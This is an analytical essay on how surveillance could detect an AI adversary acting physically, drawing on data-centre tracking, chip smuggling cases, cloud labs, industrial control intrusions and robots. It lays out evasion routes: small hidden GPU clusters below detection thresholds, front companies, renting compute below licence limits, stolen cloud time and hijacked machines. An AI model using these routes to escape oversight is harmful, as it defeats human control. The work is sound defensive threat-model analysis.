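So the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. They estimate that, because so few people finished, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The models also date from mid-2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Writers at IFP, which helped pay for the trial, would bet that it will be the last, or nearly the last, null result of its kind. They may be right about newer models, but nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle it.

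Some of the difficulty was in manual skill and visual judgement. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them without contamination. This gives an AI adversary a reason to want a trained helper. Monrad and colleagues are starting a programme on contract research organisations and automated laboratories, which sell that skill.

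The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show whether purchase controls would have stopped anyone. Participants chose from a stock list that included items they didn't need. The AI group made its first requests sooner but asked for the right materials no more often than the others. Each wrong choice delayed a participant somewhat, but outside the trial it would also have meant placing another order with a supplier under a name and delivery address.

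## Buildings, guarded sites and computing hardware

Some of an AI adversary's plans would need a new building, and the clearest example is training a stronger successor. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so the adversary would probably need that many too.

### The traces of a new facility

A builder first needs land, and the purchase normally goes into a public register, as does any company formed to make it. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, an infrastructure newsletter, claims that public filings pointed to xAI's first data centre in Memphis 187 days before xAI announced it in June 2024. The filings include a new Wyoming company and a utility's right to run a power line across a plot. The newsletter appears to have picked them out afterwards, when it was obvious which ones mattered, whereas a county clerk sees a great many filings that lead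 nowhere.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the non-profit institute finds and measures sites for its open database of AI data centres. Air quality permits are among its best sources. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and because the exhaust pollutes the air, permit applications usually state how many generators there will be and how powerful they are. Some applications include blueprints, but not every local government puts these documents online.

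Contractors and their workers know where the site is, and some of them talk about it. Epoch learned about Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana partly from a construction firm that discussed its work there.

The site also needs electricity. A large data centre has its own substation, and the utility must agree to supply the power. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, cites a Memphis utility document from May 2025 showing that xAI's first site, Colossus 1, was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid and that xAI had asked for another 150.

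The transformers, generators, cooling units and finally the servers are then delivered. Imported equipment has a customs declaration, and Epoch AI launched a tool in October 2026 that uses customs records to estimate how much AI computing power each country has imported.

Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which the building has to remove. The cooling units usually stand outside or on the roof, where analysts can count the fans and estimate how much power the chips draw. Seven cooling towers at a Google data centre in Omaha had an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

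Satellites can follow most of this. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 arrive roughly every three days and are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Commercial images show individual fans. Epoch's researchers read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through images of the county, noticed a large patch of bare earth and recognised the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

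### Colossus 2

Colossus 2, also in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, the new name for Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI ranks it as the largest known AI data centre in the world, with 1,246 megawatts available for computing hardware, excluding cooling. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch puts the site's computing capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, a unit analysts use to add up different kinds of chips by measuring each against the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

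These numbers are approximate and go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind an Amazon site in Indiana. It also states that only about 80% of Epoch's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's June 2026 estimates for Colossus 2 agree more closely than that. They were about 850 megawatts based on the cooling units, 900 based on the power supply, and at least 830 based partly on a company filing.

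CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reports that xAI had 200 megawatts running at its Memphis site six months after acquiring it. The company was aiming to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). Large AI sites generally take between just over a year and 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). An inspector who checked satellite images once a year could miss most of a build as fast as the one in Memphis.

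Financing a site also leaves evidence. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion in August, when the site was smaller. Someone has to lend or invest that much, and lenders ask what the money is for.

To get power quickly, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* says xAI bought a former power plant there and that state regulators let it run turbines for a year without a permit. The federal Environmental Protection Agency disagreed, restating in January 2026 that a permit must come first. Nearly two weeks later, in late January, reporters flew a thermal drone over the plant and filmed turbines running. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* counts 27 unpermitted turbines there. Mississippi issued the permit in March, according to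 *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026).

Something similar had already happened at Colossus 1, where aerial photographs showed 35 turbines but the eventual permit covered 15. Campaigners published thermal images of the site, hoping the health department would step in. A lawyer for the campaigners says in Floodlight's *A different set of rules* that it never did, and county officials maintained that no permit was needed.

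A camera showed what the permit files left out, but xAI wasn't hiding the data centre, and its link to the turbines was public knowledge. An AI adversary would need a front company that could raise billions of dollars and answer questions from regulators, neighbours and the press for a year or more, which seems very hard to keep up.

### A hundred chips on an industrial estate

Suppose instead that the adversary has a small company with human directors, and the company rents a unit on an industrial estate to house about 100 H100 chips. At eight chips per server, that is thirteen servers.

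A site that draws around 100 kilowatts leaves almost none of the traces that Colossus 2 did. The company buys or clears no land, and the site needs no new substation. It may need a permit for electrical work, but probably not for a row of diesel generators. The company hires an electrician and an air-conditioning installer, and the servers arrive in one or two vans. From above, the building looks like its neighbours, with an air-conditioning unit on the roof.

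A few ordinary records remain, such as the lease, the electricity bills and the carrier's record of what it delivered and where. The purchase is probably the most noticeable step. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* mentions an order for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, and at that price thirteen would cost about $3.7 million. A bank might well ask a new company about a payment of that size, though many start-ups buy AI servers and can readily explain the purchase.

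A site like this is far too small to train a leading AI model by today's methods, but running one takes much less hardware. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model which needed 10,000 or even 100,000 chips for training can run on a single cluster of only a few chips. A hundred chips could therefore run several copies of an AI adversary.

### Where detection fails

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory asked how small a computing facility can be before nobody can reliably find it. (A GPU is the type of chip that most AI systems run on.) They were considering international agreements to limit AI development, so they assumed that a state or a company would be hiding the chips. An AI adversary would leave much the same physical traces.

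The paper divides enforcement into three problems. Inspectors must make sure that monitored chips aren't used to break the agreement, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that no existing chips are at hidden sites. For each problem, the paper looks for the facility size at which a control stops working. That size matters because a given capability requires less and less hardware.

The table gives their figures for finding hidden facilities. The numbers of data centres are estimates that the paper takes from earlier research.

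| Size in H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | What stands outside | Data centres worldwide at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

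A building housing 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but its cooling equipment would suit a building many times larger, and the mismatch is visible in satellite images. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the mismatch disappears, and at 100 the building uses a type of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

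In electricity records, a data centre's high, steady load day and night distinguishes it from most offices, but not from cold stores, telephone exchanges, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. A 100-kilowatt site could also be hard to pick out among the millions of commercial customers in the United States alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to find below that. If the owner does try to hide a site, they can't rule out a secret one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chip sales give a rough limit on how much hardware could be hidden. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the rest probably have ordinary owners too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million may be unaccounted for.

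The satellite result rests on one analysis, in which a program classified satellite images of buildings. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a program built from public images. But even data centres that operate openly and legally are hard to list. Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026 (plausible range 30% to 79%), and Epoch says the smaller data centres it hasn't found could add up to a lot of capacity.

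In this analysis, controlling new chips is much easier than detecting hidden computing capacity, because few places make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector can count chips as they leave a factory, whether the next owner installs them in groups of 100,000 or 100. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as smaller facilities become a concern, preventing uncontrolled acquisition will stay tractable while detecting hidden capacity will become intractable.

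This result assumes a system that doesn't exist. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from factory to data centre, authorities would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and any factory that inspectors couldn't track would stop production. The analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, how the United States and China would check on each other, and consumer graphics cards, which gamers buy in shops. The researchers also concede that stealing enough chips from a lorry gets easier as the number needed falls.

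The size of facility that monitors need to detect may fall quickly. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by between 3 and 60 times a year. If that continued, training that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 of the same chips after a little over four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate. This range is too wide to support much of a forecast, but even the slow rate would make satellites less useful for monitoring. One proposed agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Satellites could not find a group that small, so monitors would have to depend on sales records, declarations and informers.

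### New chips and chips already sold

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about advanced AI. In an argument published in August 2026, he says tracking the production of new chips is "considerably easier than tracking existing chips that have already been sold and distributed", because new chips come from the same few factories. Chips already sold have thousands of owners. Some of these chips are in military data centres that no government would open to a rival's inspectors, and smuggled ones may have no formal records.

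He wants governments to locate existing chips now and to require that new ones report their location in order to work. He also suggests limiting what small buyers can purchase directly and offering them remote access to large data centres instead. The thirteen servers on the industrial estate would then be difficult to buy. But the same policy would make renting more common, and an AI adversary can rent without having anything delivered.

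Chips that have already been sold will make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A good registration system for new chips could therefore cover most of the world's capacity within a few years, even if it missed every chip sold earlier. That would help against an adversary that needs a large share of the world's computing power, but much less against one that needs only a hundred old chips.

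### Smuggling as a test of export controls

American limits on selling advanced chips to China are the closest thing to a real-world test of hardware control. Exporters have needed a licence since October 2022, and smugglers have had a strong incentive to evade that requirement.

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The best public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

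Epoch arrived at this figure in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that court cases and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing. Epoch lowered this number for claims that may be false and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate depends heavily on a guess that authorities and reporters have noticed about a quarter of the diverted chips. Epoch based that guess partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%.

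Trade statistics are consistent with large leaks. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of them to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Individual shipments are far harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, searched trade records for restricted Nvidia chips going to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It found 50 shipments over about three years, worth $13.4 million in total.

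In a case involving far more money, American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company in South-East Asia. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, has pleaded guilty. Of the other two, one denies the charges and one is a fugitive. According to the indictment, the servers had already gone to China when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect them in December 2025, so Sun and another man had filled a warehouse with thousands of dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers, as The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes.

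In this case, a camera and an inspection covered the same warehouse, and the footage became evidence. By then the scheme had been running for about two years. During a few weeks in spring 2025, at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. Prosecutors say he used false paperwork to ship $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, relabelled them with an invented brand and declared them as generic computer parts. Prison sentences can be as short as a year and a day, which a Californian court gave one man in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, *Chinese National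 Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026).

On this evidence, export controls made chips more expensive and slower to get, but didn't stop determined buyers. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. This is a poor result for controls on a product with so few makers. Koopmanschap and Barten's system would track each chip after its sale, which the American rules never did, so the result doesn't refute them. But it does show how much depends on that tracking, which nobody has built.

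An AI adversary would probably have an easier time getting chips than the smugglers. It doesn't need hundreds of thousands of them, and small orders attract less attention. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation, whereas Epoch's list of cases also includes a college student with six chips. The adversary also has no particular need to get chips into China. Export rules apply when goods leave the country, so they wouldn't apply to a company in Ohio that buys thirteen servers for a unit in Ohio.

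### Renting and stealing computing time

An adversary that rents computing power does not need a new building. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million are available for commercial rent. A customer renting 100 of them would use about one in every 90,000 available.

One more customer changes a data centre's heat and power draw too little for anyone outside to notice. Epoch says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre sometimes doesn't reveal who uses it. In August, the known users of Colossus 2 were SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor, and nobody could have distinguished them by satellite.

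Only the account and the payment are left. A customer with a hundred chips is also well below the threshold of roughly 750 at which the American licence rule of November 2026 applies.

An AI can also move onto new hardware quickly. The strongest openly available models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, which a connection of one gigabit per second can copy in a little over two hours. People may still carry larger amounts of data by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there, according to Fortune (2025). The engineers passed passport desks and airport cameras, but it is not unusual for an engineer to have a hard drive in his luggage.

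Stealing computing time leaves even less physical evidence. For years, criminals have broken into other people's cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and the owners often find out from the bill. A thief who took a small share of a large company's computing could stay hidden for longer, because nobody at the company knows exactly what the bill should be. The only signs are in usage records and login logs, so physical security controls would not detect the theft.

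### Fences, badges and guards

Some materials, such as weapons-grade uranium and the live samples in a high-security pathogen laboratory, exist only in particular buildings. An AI adversary that needs them has to get someone or something into or out of a guarded site.

Investigators vet an applicant before the site lets her in, checking her criminal record, debts and foreign contacts. For staff with access to certain nuclear materials, the US Department of Energy repeats medical and psychological assessments every year and adds random drug tests. These checks depend on a dangerous employee having something in her past or behaviour that gives her away. They work less well on an honest employee who has been deceived about what she is doing.

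A badge shows that its holder is allowed to enter, and a code or fingerprint ties the badge to one person. Neither shows why that person has come in that day. Colleagues and guards have to judge that, and they notice when someone turns up in the wrong place or at a strange hour. Cameras let guards see more of the site, provided the cameras work and someone is watching the screens.

On 28 July 2012 these arrangements failed at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which stores much of America's highly enriched uranium. Before dawn, three peace activists, the oldest an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice, cut through several fences and walked to the storage building. They painted slogans on its outer wall, splashed it with blood and struck it with hammers.

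The Energy Department's inspector general found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in how guards responded to alarms. An important camera had been broken for about six months. The fence sensors detected the intruders, but staff had got used to the sensors' many false alarms. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work.

The activists never got into the building, and its thick walls would have kept them from the uranium even if no guard had come. We can't estimate how often such sites fail from one break-in, and the operator dismissed the guard contractor afterwards. Still, three people with bolt cutters and no inside help reached the wall of one of the best-defended buildings in the United States. The equipment raised an alarm, but the people who received it already had an innocent explanation for it.

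The fence at Y-12 would not have stopped an intruder on the network, even with every camera working. Gates and guards stop people because a body has to go through an opening, but data comes in by cable or radio, where guards can't see it. A site with excellent physical security may still neglect its network security. An intruder on the network may be able to operate machines inside the perimeter without anyone passing the gate.

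A site can partly close this gap by keeping its most important computers off the internet. Someone then has to carry the data in, so an intrusion again requires action in the physical world. Iran kept the control computers at its Natanz enrichment plant separate from the internet, yet malware known as Stuxnet reached them and damaged centrifuges. Researchers generally think it travelled on a USB stick, possibly carried by an engineer who didn't know it was there. Security checks might not have flagged him, because he would have had a valid badge and a legitimate reason to be on site.

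A person or a machine still has to carry material out. Nuclear sites therefore have radiation monitors at their exits that check everyone, including trusted employees.

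## Machines that can act without a person present

If an AI adversary can send commands to a pump installed at a waterworks years ago, it can run the pump without a new visitor, a delivery or a construction site that satellites could photograph. The pump's original purchase and delivery left records, but they show only that a water company bought a pump.

Machines already in place are therefore the main exception to the idea that an adversary comes within reach of surveillance built for people when it acts physically. The size of the exception depends partly on who can send the machines commands. It also depends on supplies and repairs, because a machine uses energy and materials and eventually breaks, and somebody has to bring it what it needs. The machine's operator may also have checks, such as a pressure alarm or a phone call with a new customer.

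### Plants run from a control room

Industrial control systems are the computers, sensors and switches that run power grids, waterworks and factories. A sensor might measure the pressure in a tank, and a controller might open a valve if the pressure gets too high. Staff follow the readings on screens, sometimes from another town. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at RAND (2025) point out in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that engineers have often added network connections to older control equipment.

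In December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Nobody had to enter a substation, so a camera at the fence would have shown nothing unusual. Workers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. The intruders were people, probably working for Russia, but an AI adversary with the same access could have sent the same commands.

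A hijacked plant can do only what its builders equipped it to do. A substation can disconnect a town but can't make anything. A factory can process only what is in its tanks or what the next lorry brings. Remote control of a plant is therefore much more useful for causing damage than for building things.

Many plants have a separate safety system, with its own sensors, that stops the process if it goes outside set limits. In 2017 intruders reached this system at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but their interference made it shut the plant down, and investigators eventually found them. Mechanical relief valves don't depend on software. A control room screen offers less protection, because whoever takes over the control system may also control what the screen shows. At Natanz, Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while it damaged the centrifuges.

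Fuel, chemicals and spare parts keep arriving under the plant's usual contracts, and a driver delivering chlorine to a waterworks can't tell who is running the pumps.

### A laboratory in a browser

A cloud laboratory uses automated equipment to run experiments that customers submit over the internet. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how a customer uses one. The customer creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information, then specifies the experiment in the laboratory's software. The customer may send samples or use materials the laboratory has in stock. Robots carry out the instructions, and the customer can often follow the data in near real time and change the experiment as it runs. The customer then downloads the results, and the laboratory sometimes ships back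 what it made.

A customer who only wants to know which of a thousand mixtures works best can get the answer as a file, but one who wants the mixture itself needs someone to receive a parcel, which a carrier and perhaps customs officers will handle. Samples that cross a border in either direction may also need an export licence if they are on a control list or if the authorities suspect they are meant for weapons. Export law can apply to data as well, but Brockmann and colleagues think an exemption for basic research could cover most of what these laboratories produce.

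They also see limits on misuse. A cloud laboratory could help develop and test a weapon, but large-scale production and weaponisation would remain serious obstacles, and military-scale production would almost certainly attract attention. The customer still needs some laboratory experience to plan an experiment and foresee how it might fail. Nobody is at the bench to catch a mistake early, and the robots can't yet perform every technique.

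### GPT-5 and 36,000 reactions

The best-known test of an AI-directed laboratory had the harmless aim of making a protein more cheaply. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company connected its GPT-5 model to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm in Boston. The laboratory made the protein outside living cells, using machinery extracted from them. The protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much each mixture has produced.

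GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for each batch. A program checked that the robots could physically carry out the design, and the robots then combined the liquids, incubated them and measured the glow. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plastic plates and cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the best published result.

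In the technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that GPT-5 designed 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures. The slightly larger totals given earlier presumably include follow-up tests. The work took six months. Two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. On one, GPT-5 got a unit conversion wrong, and every well contained only two sugars. This is a low error rate, although the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed the automatic check.

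People did much of the remaining work. Ginkgo staff wrote all the protocols that told the machines how to handle the plates. They prepared the reagents, loaded them with the other supplies and unloaded the used plates. When the dispensing machines proved inaccurate, staff changed several of the stock solutions and tested them by hand. They also grew the bacteria and broke them open to obtain the cell extract. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, and people bought the ones they could find for sale. The record price of $422 per gram, down from $698, comes from reactions that staff ran manually in small tubes.

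Humans also conceived the "overall scientific direction and objective", according to Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty, quoted in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper whose record it was trying to beat. Staff switched to better DNA and improved the cell extract at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the gain was due to GPT-5. It had, however, proposed one of the rival team's main savings before it saw their paper.

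Who handled the materials matters more here than how much credit GPT-5 deserves. Software made most of the decisions about what to mix, and robots did most of the mixing, including the kind of careful liquid handling that the novices in the Boston trial had to teach themselves. People still handled supplies and repairs to the process. OpenAI lists the need for human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent handling among the project's limitations.

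The work used little liquid, even though reagents and consumables are the main cost of running such a laboratory. Smith and colleagues report almost 150,000 data points from six months of reactions, each using 20 microlitres, which is less than half a drop. All of that liquid would come to about three litres.

### How cloud laboratories check their customers

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay from March 2026, counts only a handful of cloud laboratories that outside scientists can hire. Contracts with Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the main providers, reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own specialised software, so its engineers have to help new customers convert a protocol into instructions the machines can run. According to the essay, the provider will ask about the protocol and its purpose, and someone who wanted to make a pathogen would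 face "some awkward conversations".

These conversations are a better check than most sellers of laboratory supplies can offer, because an expert looks at the whole experiment. But they happen largely because the technology is hard to use. Providers have strong commercial reasons to make it easier, and the conversations may get shorter as they succeed. In the same month as the essay, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened its laboratory of more than 70 instruments to researchers through a web browser. An AI-driven agent is central to the service.

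Ginkgo Bioworks' *General Terms & Conditions* (2025) sets formal requirements close to those of an ordinary business contract. A customer must be a properly established organisation, and the people who use the platform must be its employees or contractors. Payment is normally by bank transfer. An AI adversary would need a front company or the login of someone at a real one. The terms define a protocol as the sequence of operations, excluding the identity of the customer's biological materials unless the customer reveals it. A complete log of the robots' actions may therefore not show what was in the wells. These terms cover Ginkgo's automation business in general, and the company may require more of particular customers.

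Brockmann and colleagues worry that limited screening might not stop a determined customer who can hide their identity and intentions. As with rented computing, signs of automation would prove little, because these companies advertise experiments designed by AI.

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* recommends that laboratories screen both the DNA and the protocol, verify their customers and agree on common standards, so that a refused customer can't go to a competitor. For much dangerous work, the essay rates contract research organisations, where people do the experiments, as a greater risk than cloud labs, because the work is too customised for robots. But human staff also make it easier to detect an AI adversary, because they handle the samples for weeks and can ask what the samples are for.

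### Robots and the next software update

Unlike a cloud laboratory, which stays in one building and has a company responsible for it, robots move around, and their owners keep them in homes, depots and shops. Vermeer and colleagues note that millions of robots are already in use, including self-driving cars, drones, warehouse robots and household machines, and warn that such robots may be "a software update away" from serving an AI adversary. They are mainly concerned about future systems that combine good mobility and skilful hands with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

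A robot is a computer with motors, so an intruder who breaks into its software can make it do whatever its body allows. Robots of the same model tend to run the same software, so a single flaw could give an intruder access to thousands of them at once. The intruder could be a hostile state or an AI acting on its own, and more capable AI might make it easier to break into robots and to coordinate many of them.

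Hijacking robots would remove the slowest part of using human proxies, which is finding them. Robots also don't need to be persuaded, and they wouldn't tell a friend about the job afterwards, as a person might. But a robot's owner may notice that it is missing, and most robots sold today would be of little use for tasks such as moving crates. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner, could do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

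The researchers are fairly optimistic about existing safeguards. Engineers already know how to protect machines that combine software with moving parts, and in most settings those methods could keep the risk under control "if properly applied". That is a significant condition, since many owners of connected devices never change the password. The researchers think special limits, or bans in sensitive places, may be needed for robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable AI.

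One proposal would make reprogramming a robot a physical act again, by having robots accept software updates only while at rest and connected by wire to an authorised charging station. This would stop an outsider from reprogramming a moving robot by radio, but an adversary that had broken into the manufacturer could deliver a malicious update through the authorised station. Another would have robots broadcast their location and status to nearby people and control systems, giving machines something like a number plate.

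The simplest proposal is to leave out any ability that a robot's job doesn't require. A cleaning robot without arms can't open a cabinet, whatever software it runs. But buyers want versatile robots, and manufacturers are trying to build them. Vermeer and colleagues concede that almost any broad restriction would have an economic cost, and that inspectors would struggle to check compliance across so many machines. They want governments to set standards before designs become hard to change.

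### What humanoid robots can do so far

Humanoids are the robots most likely to replace a hired helper, because they could in principle use the same doors, tools and vans as people. They are still rare. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an *Asterisk* magazine interview with Cotra and Lee, Cotra gives a rough production figure of "thousands or tens of thousands" of units and says the robots aren't very useful yet.

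Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, the successor to ARC Evals, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, agree that current models can walk around and pick things up. Lee explains that dancing looks impressive but is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly a matter of physics. Picking up an object without crushing it is much harder because the robot has to apply exactly the right force. Cotra mentions Google DeepMind videos in which robots cope with slight changes in their surroundings, a modest ability compared with that of a human furniture mover.

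So an adversary that hijacked a humanoid robot today would gain a clumsy and probably conspicuous helper. Neighbours who would ignore a courier might well film a robot carrying a box.

### Cotra and Lee on AI without people

The interview is about a much more distant possibility, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. This means AI systems with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee thinks the chance is less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is about fifty years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

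Part of the disagreement is about hands. Lee calls the human hand "miraculous" because of its many touch sensors and precise movements, and he doubts that any robot on sale comes close. Cotra suspects that the robots' main weakness is their software, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that robots might make up for a poorer sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar alongside cameras. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

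Lee considers repair at least as important. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Some of his caution comes from Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to spread everywhere. The company has grown since, but the robots are still not everywhere, probably because of maintenance, thin margins and the human labour they need.

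Cotra asks whether forecasters should simply extend the trend once good robots exist and production doubles every year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, production would reach about 10 million a year after ten years, 100 million after a little over thirteen and a billion after just under seventeen. Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so this growth would be fast enough for her forecast. Lee doesn't think a working prototype exists yet, but he expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from one to 100 million or a billion robots, which is consistent with annual doubling.

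The sum also shows why repair matters so much. All 10 million robots would be at work after ten years if every one lasted, but if each had to be scrapped after a week, only about 100,000 would be working at any moment, even at the tenth year's rate of production.

Tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong otherwise. Cotra replies that AI companies will probably train systems on this knowledge before then, because chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable. Very capable AI might also work out this knowledge from textbooks and experiments, though badly at first.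 Lee wonders whether physical labour is the bottleneck, since factories have presumably already automated routine tasks and keep people for unusual ones.

Lee expects that in much of the economy, a specialised machine will do 95% to 99% of a job and a person will do the rest, such as setting down a box of parts beside a robot that can't walk. If a mine in Chile supplies a necessary material, somebody has to be at that mine. He therefore thinks an AI-run society would need tens of millions of human workers, even if they only followed instructions through an earpiece. Cotra guesses that today's AI population also depends on tens of millions of people, but she thinks the number could fall to thousands well before AI is fully self-sufficient.

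For surveillance, the number of people AI production needs matters more than the date it reaches zero. Tens of millions of people can't keep a secret, and many of them would stop work if they learned what they were supporting. Cotra warns that once production needs only a few hundred or a few thousand people, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough to sustain it. She would like researchers to map the whole production chain and track how many people it needs, which nobody seems to have done.

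Lee and Cotra would change their minds on much the same evidence. Lee is watching the number, cost and repairability of humanoids, and Cotra wants a graph of how robotic hands are improving. She would also extend her timeline if general-purpose robotics stagnated. But she also allows for a path in which very capable AI develops small self-replicating machines based partly on biology, and humanoid production figures and improvements in robotic hands would give little warning of that.

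### What a machine still needs delivered

When a machine replaces a human helper, surveillance can no longer detect the helper's face, phone or payment records, and there is no helper who might refuse or tell someone about the plan. The machine still needs supplies, as the table shows.

| Machine | Human touchpoint that disappears | Physical needs that remain | Who may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant under remote control | An intruder at the gate | Fuel, raw materials, spare parts | Plant staff and regular suppliers |
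| Cloud laboratory | A hired technician in rented premises | Reagents, plates and samples; a parcel if the customer wants the product | Laboratory staff and carriers |
| Self-driving van | The driver | Charging or fuel, tyres, someone or something to load it | The owner, depot staff and road cameras |
| Humanoid robot | The hired helper | Electricity, replacement parts and repairs | The owner and the repairer |

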